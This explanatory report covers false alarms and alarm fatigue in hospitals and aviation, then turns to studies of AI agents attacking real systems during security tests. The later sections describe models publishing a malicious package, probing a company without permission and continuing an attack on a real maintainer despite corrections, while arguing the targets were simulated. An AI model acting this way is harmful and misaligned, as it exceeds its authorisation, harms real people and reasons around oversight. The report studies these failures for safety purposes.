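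Lambert interpreted the rise as doctors catching more of their own mistakes, but the evidence for this is mixed. He had expected fewer retract-and-reorder events, because doctors who caught an error before signing the order would not need to cancel it later, but the number did not fall. At best, the alerts may have exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But some doctors may instead have abandoned an order because the alert was a nuisance, then ordered the same common drug for their next patient. The study had no randomised comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted the New York hospitals partway through.

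### Checking the patient instead of the record

Staff can also leave a medical device in the wrong mode. In the winter of 2004–05, the anaesthesiologist Ann Lofsky described such a case in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. During a gallbladder operation, an anaesthesiologist stopped the ventilator so that the patient's breathing would not blur an X-ray. The film got stuck under the operating table, and he went to help the technician free it. The operation resumed, but he had forgotten to restart the ventilator. He realised this only when he noticed that the patient's heart had slowed severely, and the patient died.

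The ventilator's own controls could not have shown whether the pause was still intended. Like a terrain warning in an aircraft, a monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath can detect the problem without that information, because the reading drops when breathing stops for any reason. But its alarm would also sound during the intended pause, which tempts staff to silence it in advance. If the pause ended automatically after a short time, nobody would have to remember to end it.

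Other checks compare a device's settings with the doctor's orders, so they depend on how accurate and current the record of those orders is. *The Generalizability of a Medication Administration Discrepancy Detection System* describes software that looked for changes in drug doses that no order explained. In one case, it flagged a change in an infusion's rate that staff had documented 76 minutes before the order appeared in the system. The change was correct, because a doctor had already ordered it aloud at the bedside. The software already allowed for a delay of 30 minutes, and extending this to 60 made little difference to the total number of discrepancies.

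A check of this kind can also miss a real error. In the German case, where the pump was set for propofol but its syringe held remifentanil, the settings could have matched the order. To catch the error, a person or a barcode reader would have had to check the syringe.

Hospitals increasingly check a patient's identity by scanning a barcode on their wristband before giving treatment. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis of blood samples that carried one patient's name but contained another's blood. Such errors were less than a third as common at facilities that identified patients electronically as at those that relied on manual checks, though the facilities may have differed in other ways. Unlike a confirmation click, scanning provides evidence from the patient's actual wrist.

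Staff can defeat even this check by keeping a copy of the wristband and scanning it away from the bedside. The software then accepts the scan, although it has only compared two copies of the hospital's record.

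## What have false alarms cost in cockpits and hospitals?

Most alarms that nurses and air traffic controllers receive are false or give no useful information. Faulty sensors and badly chosen settings cause some of these. But when the danger is rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is very accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Three numbers determine how many alarms are real. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it sounds. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Multiplying the hit rate by the base rate gives the proportion of cases that produce a real alarm. Multiplying the false-alarm rate by the proportion of harmless cases gives the proportion that produce a false one. Therefore:

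*share of alarms that are real = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))*

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If it examines a million cases and 100 of them are dangerous, it will catch 99 of those but also flag 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred of its alarms will be real.

A better hit rate would hardly help, since catching all 100 dangerous cases would still leave about 99% of the alarms false. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more, but it would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the base rate, for half the alarms to be real. On the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 4.8 million false alarms.

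Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because drivers are so rarely about to crash, most collision warnings will be false, even from a system that detects nearly every real threat and seldom misjudges a harmless situation.

Many alarms sound when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as a heart rate above 130. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the dangerous cases. The table shows the results of different thresholds for one imaginary monitor and the same million cases. It assumes the readings from harmless and dangerous cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

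| False-alarm rate | Dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |

To reduce both kinds of mistake, a designer needs better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart.

"False-alarm rate" can also mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 99% in the first example, not 1%. Field studies usually report that share because nobody records all the harmless moments when an alarm stayed silent.

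### Alarms at the bedside

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most of the 2.6 million alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

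Four nurses with research doctorates judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms by comparing the heart's electrical signal with other readings such as blood pressure. They found that 88.8% were false. The share was lowest, at 32%, for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. It was 97% for one type of abnormally slow rhythm. Movement caused some of the false alarms. For example, brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like a dangerously fast heartbeat.

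One patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses judged. This patient's heart signal was weak at most of the electrodes, so the monitor failed to count some beats. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

Many of the real alarms required no treatment. The monitors correctly detected 502 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device ended each one. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

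Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms from "unnecessary" ones. A false alarm corresponds to no threat and makes no sense to the driver, while an unnecessary alarm correctly follows the system's rule, but the driver sees no danger.

This distinction helps explain why published figures vary so much. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, reports that 72 to 99% of intensive-care alarms required no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews. Yet *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which patients had more than 900 alarms a day and only 15% were false. Both can be right because a true alarm may need no action, as when a patient's oxygen level drops but recovers before a nurse arrives. False alarms may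 be especially common in newborn units. *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration* cites a study that counted over 177 alarms per heart monitor per day, more than 95% of them false.

### Overridden drug alerts

Doctors override most of the alerts that warn them a drug they are ordering may be unsafe for the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

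The override rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts were any good, because doctors can override useful and useless alerts at almost the same rate. In a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, doctors overrode 77% of alerts about allergies and 78% of alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers who checked the patients' records considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

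Only five of the 23 studies examined whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients. All five found more harmful drug effects.

Newer data also suggest that many alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a hospital whose software raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 drug orders in 2019 and 2020. Reviewers examined 382 of the alerts and considered 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. However, they had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. The diagnosis-mismatch alerts had a much lower yield, at least for intercepting wrong-patient orders, at about one per 4,000 alerts.

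### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Hospital staff call it "alarm fatigue" when people hear so many alarms that they stop responding properly. It became a public issue in the United States in 2010, after a patient died at a well-known hospital. Drew and colleagues report that the monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

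The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, later reported 98 alarm-related incidents over about three years, 80 of them fatal. False alarms do not explain all of these. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* lists other causes of alarm-related errors, including equipment faults, confusing controls and too few staff.

*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a 2024 survey of 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo, found that 85% of the nurses and 69% of the technicians thought frequent false alarms reduced attention or response.

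Researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they lack evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but a survey that small could easily miss a modest difference. The term is also open to the same criticism as "loss of situation awareness", because it can't explain why nobody responded to an alarm if the lack of response is the only evidence of fatigue.

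Laboratory experiments can separate compliance, which means acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed dangers to reduce only reliance, because an alarm that often sounds for no reason may still never miss a real danger.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its permitted range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. After practice, each student completed 80 trials, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

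One group of students had no help, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded in a harmless trial but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students with faulty alarms which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | Average response time when the alarm was right | Average tracking error |
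|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.41 seconds | 131 or less |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 243 |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds | 182 |
| None | 0.91 seconds (same trials) | 131 or less |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students who got false alarms still responded to 93% of the real failures that set off the alarm, but they took almost twice as long as students with no alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse than the students with no alarm at telling failures from harmless readings.

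False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Before any alarm or failure had occurred in a trial, however, they followed the target less accurately than the students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss, so false alarms could damage their trust in the whole system more than misses do.

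Misses, by contrast, did not slow people's responses to real alarms. The students caught about 95% of the failures their alarm missed, though watching the gauge so closely seems to have made their tracking worse.

Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one student for unusually poor tracking. Failures were also far more common than they would be in a cockpit or hospital. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can affect behaviour even while an alarm is silent, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in real workplaces.

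### Do air traffic controllers ignore real alerts?

Computers warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close together or one is flying too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres that handle traffic between airports, or to 44% of those at facilities nearer to airports. For altitude warnings, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as letting two aircraft get too close.

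*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts and 87 to 97% of altitude warnings were nuisance alerts, meaning that they followed the computer's rules but gave the air traffic controller no useful information. The lower estimates match the shares of alerts that got no response. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert about two thirds of the time, and the higher estimates include those alerts too.

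Investigators have partly blamed some aircraft collisions on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms that are often false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in radar records of 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. If false alerts made controllers trust the alerts less, those at the centres with the most false alerts should have ignored more of the real ones or responded more slowly.

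The researchers found no sign of either. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that any of these were real. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version of the study, adds that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

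The students and the controllers faced almost the same share of false alarms. In the laboratory, 32 of the 72 alarms (44%) were false. So the share of false alarms can't explain why one group responded more slowly and the other apparently did not.

A more likely explanation is that controllers already know what is happening, because they watch the aircraft on radar throughout and can often tell at a glance whether an alert is real. The students had to work out what a confusing gauge meant while doing something else. Wickens and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Controllers relied more on the alerting system when a conflict was hard to visualise, but they were also less likely to act on its alerts in those cases.

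A nurse looking after several patients is often closer to the students' position, because checking an alarm can mean leaving one patient to look at another. The same is true of someone who has to read a long transcript to check an alarm about an AI agent.

The controller study included only about 270 real alerts, so it could not have detected a lapse that happens once in thousands of alerts, though even a lapse that rare might cause a collision. It also compared only a few centres, which may have differed in ways other than their false alerts.

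Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not need to change its conflict-alert rules substantially, but Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Neither study could measure the effect of alerts that someone had already switched off, as happened at Guam.

### Guam, 1997

On the night of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early on its way to Guam's airport and hit a hill about three miles short of it, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

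On Korean Air Flight 801, the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain knew this when he briefed his crew, according to the cockpit recording quoted in the US accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000). About 28 minutes later, the flight engineer asked whether the signal was working, and the captain said "yes, yes, it's working". The first officer said it was not usable. The captain became preoccupied with the question and lost track of where the aircraft was on its approach.

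Guam had a warning system on the ground that compared each aircraft's reported altitude with a map of the terrain. If an aircraft was too low, the system alerted a controller, who could have the pilots warned by radio. The system had produced many nuisance alerts, and in 1993 FAA technicians prepared new software that switched off the warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar. This left warnings active only in a ring one mile wide at the edge of the system's range, less than 4% of the area it had covered.

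FAA staff intended this as a temporary solution. It took effect in February 1995 and was still in place 30 months later when the aircraft crashed. FAA inspectors had noticed it in July 1995 but recorded it only as information, so nobody had to follow it up. The April 1997 inspection report did not mention it. After the crash, the agency could not explain the specific reasons for the change.

Investigators then ran the system with its original settings on the flight's data and found that it would have alerted the radar controller 64 seconds before the crash. The controller would have had to call the airport tower, which would then have had to call the crew. The investigators concluded that there was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill.

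It is less certain that the crew would have responded to a controller's warning. They did not react to several automatic callouts, and when one warned that they were descending too fast, the first officer replied "sink rate okay". The captain began to abandon the landing only about four seconds before impact. If he had done so eight seconds earlier, when a callout announced that they were at their minimum height, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet. A controller's warning might have been harder to dismiss than another automatic callout, and could have come much earlier. FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the investigators' conclusions, gives the crew's failures as the probable cause and the disabled warning system as a contributing factor.

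The false alarms at Guam therefore did harm by leading the FAA to disable the system years earlier, not by causing a controller to ignore a real alarm. The pilot in Nepal who switched off his terrain warning made a similar decision for one aircraft, but the decision at Guam affected every flight, and the pilots could not tell from their instruments that the protection was gone.

The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the FAA also checked all 193 sites that had the system. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the system's settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites found another area without warnings, at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA had not known about. The FAA then began testing these systems whenever it approved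 a new radar, and periodically afterwards.

### Removing alarms without losing the real ones

The intensive-care data suggest that some alarms could be turned off with almost no loss. The San Francisco hospital had set its monitors to sound an alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, though the manufacturer's default was a silent message. This produced 4,361 alarms in a month, about a third of those the nurses judged. Nearly 95% were false, and guidelines recommend no treatment even for the real ones. None of them coincided with an emergency call for a patient whose heart or breathing had stopped.

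Other alarms sounded too soon. Monitors in the cardiac unit sounded an alarm for changes in the heart's electrical signal that can mean the heart isn't getting enough blood. Doctors look for a change that lasts at least a minute, but only 9% of the 6,196 alarms lasted that long. A one-minute delay would have removed the other 91%, but it would also have delayed every real alarm by a minute, which is far too long for ventricular fibrillation.

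Staff can also adjust the settings for each patient. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, but the alarm limit remained at 130. The heart-rate alarms and repeated alarms for the irregular rhythm, which everyone already knew about, averaged 211 an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped most of the heart-rate alarms, but a rise to 145 would not have triggered one.

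These estimates come from recorded alarms rather than a trial of the new settings, so they show how many alarms would disappear but not whether nurses would respond better to the ones that remained.

A second source of evidence can reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold. In the opening example, a second check could also catch 99% of dangerous cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with errors independent of the first check's. Sounding an alarm only when both checks flag a case would then leave 98 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about half the alarms would be real instead of one in a hundred.

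Signals used to check each other should make independent mistakes, but this is hard to achieve. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose movements, perhaps from brushing teeth, made six of the seven views of the heart signal look like a dangerous rhythm. The same movements disturbed the breathing signal, which showed an impossible 162 breaths a minute. A monitor that checked the heart alarm against breathing could have wrongly confirmed it. Blood pressure, blood oxygen and the one clean view of the heart all showed a normal pulse, but the bedside screen did not normally display that view. The nurses used evidence like this to sort nearly all the alarms correctly, but they did so after the event, when they could take their time.

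Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed letting air traffic controllers silence an alert only until the situation changes, and making alerts more prominent as a danger gets closer. They did not test either idea. Silencing that ended automatically would at least have prevented a temporary fix like Guam's from lasting 30 months.

Hospitals can start by revising the types of drug alerts that doctors are usually right to override, and Poly and colleagues suggest beginning with those about allergies and duplicate drugs. In the outpatient study, doctors overrode 77% of the allergy alerts, nearly always appropriately, but they accepted the other 23%, so removing these alerts altogether would go too far.

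## Were the AI agents mistaken or making excuses?

Most warnings in hospitals and cockpits rely on people wanting to correct their honest mistakes. A doctor who learns that the wrong patient's record is open, for example, cancels the order. A monitor that looks for false premises in AI agents would work the same way only if the agents also stopped when they learned the truth. An agent that adopts a premise because it permits the next step may respond to a correction by finding another reason to continue. The monitor would then have to block the action as well as inform the agent.

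### How the explanation changed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were simulations. It considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test).

AISI was more cautious about its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in early August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

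By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its view. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it still blamed poor operational security, but it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Recklessness concerns what a model is prepared to do when real harm is possible, so Opus 4.7 could be reckless without believing that the company it attacked was simulated.

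In October, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in motivated reasoning during AISI's incident as well. They studied a different attack and ran their own experiments, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the two organisations had shared and discussed their findings, and AISI's researchers knew of Anthropic's September conclusions.

### The case for an honest mistake

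The July explanation still has a lot in its favour. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and had not told them which systems were off limits. A human tester whose employer said a network was sealed would also explain away a few odd signs.

The models' training may have pushed them in the same direction. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and Anthropic thinks this may bias the models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That assumption is usually correct in training. Applying it elsewhere can be an honest mistake, like that of an anaesthetist who wrongly assumes that a syringe holds the usual drug.

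A strong expectation can also justify reading evidence differently. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated (odds of 99 to 1), and then finds something twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to about 50 to 1, so the agent should still think it is in a simulation.

But ten independent findings of that strength would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving the agent with odds of about 10 to 1 that the internet was real. In practice the findings would not be fully independent, because a designer who can fake one website convincingly can probably fake others. An honest agent might therefore change its mind slowly, but it should not become more certain that it is in a simulation as the contrary evidence grows. Mythos 5 seems to have become more certain, judging by how rarely it admitted possible real-world harm when Anthropic questioned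 it at later points in the transcript.

The false briefing also does less to explain AISI's incident, because nobody told the agents there that they had no internet access. However, AISI did tell them in its standard prompt not to give up if their first approach failed.

### Showing the model its evidence one piece at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed the result of each command the model had run during the PyPI incident to a fresh copy of it, without the earlier transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems.

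During the incident, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of the time. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

The comparison between 79% and 1% is slightly unfair, because the researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the incident. But of the results on which the model took a position, it still called nearly 99% simulated.

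The internal research model showed a smaller gap, measured only over the period when it was investigating whether the internet was real. Fresh copies read 66% of the evidence from that period as real. The original model read 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Its mistake recurred when Anthropic replayed the investigation, with the model wrongly concluding 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

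These comparisons rule out the simplest mistake, in which a model cannot tell what a real website looks like. They don't show that the models were making excuses, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet access. Someone who knows that a film crew is working nearby will reasonably interpret a police car differently from someone who doesn't. A further test could show the copies the original prompt along with each result, but none of the agent's earlier actions. This would help separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of having already started an attack.

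### Making the internet look more real

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Researchers do this by resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, often after editing the transcript.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from two early points. At the first, action 58, the model was exploring what it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At the second, action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The researchers edited the latest command results to make the internet look more real or more fake, for instance by adding genuine or false security-certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns.

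At action 67, the evidence of realism raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, that share stayed between 74% and 89%. In one rerun, the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

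The model's stated belief may have affected its behaviour, since an agent can say that a target might be real while still thinking it probably isn't. Mythos 5 hardly responded to doubt about whether the target was real, but it did abandon its original route to publishing the package when the researchers inserted a flat statement that the host was on the public internet.

That is a serious fault even if the doubt was sincere. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that a gun is loaded should not pull the trigger without checking. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. In five passages of its reasoning, it responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. It was not considering a harmful action in any of these passages, so they are only weak evidence that it was generally indifferent to whether its surroundings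 were real.

The internal research model depended more clearly on its premise. It had stopped after recognising a real company's name, though it rarely did so in reruns. When Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one, the model never stopped. The researchers also tried writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it:

| Opening that Anthropic wrote | Reruns in which the model backed off within ten actions |
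|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |
| The environment is real | 100% |

This shows how the model behaves once its reasoning contains the right conclusion, but not how often it would reach that conclusion unaided. A language model also tends to stay consistent with the text that came before, even if someone else wrote it.

In a further experiment, Anthropic replayed the model's investigation of the internet and gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model read this correctly and never attacked the real targets. But it kept its goal and always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

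### Opus 4.7's mistake about permission

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company it was attacking was real, so more evidence of this should not have changed its behavior. Its false premise was that it had permission. Anthropic tested both points by adding different information to the transcript and measuring what the model did to the company's system next.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get around its access controls | Total |
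|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record had no real effect, while the access notice cut the model's engagement by about two thirds. Nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading, such as browsing public pages. Of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, this one looks most like an honest mistake, because the model mostly stopped once it had evidence against the premise its actions depended on.

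However, the notice was both evidence and a prohibition. A model that obeys signs would respond the same way even if it had never considered whether it had permission. A statement that the company had no connection with any security exercise would be a cleaner test, because it would correct the premise without forbidding anything.

If this was an honest mistake, it was also careless. When Anthropic replayed key moments without extra information, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

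### Sixteen corrections

AISI's experiment on the attempted attack on a software maintainer was a harder test, because the researchers corrected the agent's picture of the situation in many ways at once. Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, then wrote up to 16 corrections into the resulting summary, as though the model had learned these facts earlier in its work.

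Some of the corrections removed or reworded clues that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence of a simulation. Others made it explicit that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers tried nine versions, from no corrections to all 16, and ran each 25 times. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of the model's commands.

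The researchers also asked the model direct questions about the same summaries. With about four corrections, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 corrections, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

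"Continued" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so not every run ended with an attempt to deliver malicious code.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly attacked despite answering correctly.

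Mythos 5's behaviour seems unlikely to have been a simple mistake, because the model had the facts and could report them. But that doesn't mean the model was making excuses.

The corrected summary contradicted itself because the researchers had corrected the facts without deleting the plan. Its next steps still included submitting code with a hidden payload. A cautious agent would have stopped because of the contradiction, but one that simply worked through the next steps would have continued without needing an excuse.

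Mythos 5 was also told in one correction that the attack would not lead to the flag. An agent looking for any way to finish its task should then have abandoned the attack. Mythos 5 continued anyway, which suggests that it was partly following an existing plan for its own sake, much as pilots tend to keep to a plan after the reasons for it no longer apply.

The direct questions may also have made the model consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other attacks, the models never raised the danger, so they weren't arguing it away. AISI suggests that the models' safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

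### Bad arguments that all favoured simulation

When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, many of its arguments were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues asked each model whether the maintainer was real and compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument from the answers. These are some of them, with how often each appeared:

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Frequency | Why it fails |
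|---|---|---|
| The project has an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers keep one |
| Computers in the exercise network looked up GitHub and other common services | 86% | This does not connect them to the maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | So do those of many real programmers |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
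| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | The model had searched for projects that fitted the theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree with one another | 1% | Consistency is evidence against a simulation |

All 15 types of invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, not real. The researchers argue that ordinary reasoning errors would have been split more evenly between the two conclusions, and that a model whose errors all permit its current plan is probably reasoning towards the conclusion it needs. Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern either, since Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models.

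The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of excuse-making than it first appears. The maintainer was real, so a model that said otherwise had to rely on bad arguments, even if it was wrong for an innocent reason, such as a strong expectation from its training.

The way the answers changed over time is better evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 corrections, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. The researchers also asked Opus 5 to assess what Mythos 5 had learned from its commands during each run. Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, favoured a link in one, and did neither in the other six. An agent that was honestly updating its beliefs should have become less likely to say that the maintainer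 was simulated.

So something other than the evidence was shaping its answers. It may have been the goal of completing the task, as AISI thinks. It may also have been a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier actions, which Anthropic suspects contributed to the biased reasoning in its incidents.

AISI also told the models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report what they found. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. This makes it harder to explain the models' conclusions by the task alone, because an agent assigned to find the truth has less reason to prefer a convenient answer. But the investigation took place in a simulation, so it isn't clear which answer the evidence supported.

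### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It did not find a single cause.

Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of the practice runs that Anthropic examined across five models. In the flagged cases from Mythos 5's training, the model most often argued that the tests would not check for a violation (42%). It argued that the situation was not real in only 0.5% of them. The overall rate of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training. If the rewards had directly encouraged this kind of reasoning, it should have become more common.

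Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, true or not. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they could not examine the training. Anthropic's figures are evidence against the idea but do not refute it, because its search looked for cases in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. That search could miss a model that misreads a security certificate because it would be convenient if the internet were fake, since such a model may never mention a rule.

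Anthropic also found behaviour closer to that in the incidents when practice tasks used mock websites or applications. In some of these tasks, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The models sometimes guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other users' accounts or made up data, and justified this by saying that the environment was simulated. In one case, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Such behaviour appeared in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's practice runs and became rarer during training, but it was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent Claude models.

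In those tasks, the models were right that nothing was real. But a model may learn to treat "this is only a simulation" as a reason to do almost anything, and then reason the same way when it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. The mistake and the excuse could therefore have the same origin.

Biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than other models. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and had a model score the results. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 out of 10. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored somewhat worse, yet they did severe harm far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercise. Mythos 5's greater ability may explain part of the difference. In AISI's broader tests, when Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle, and a more capable model can overcome more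 of those.

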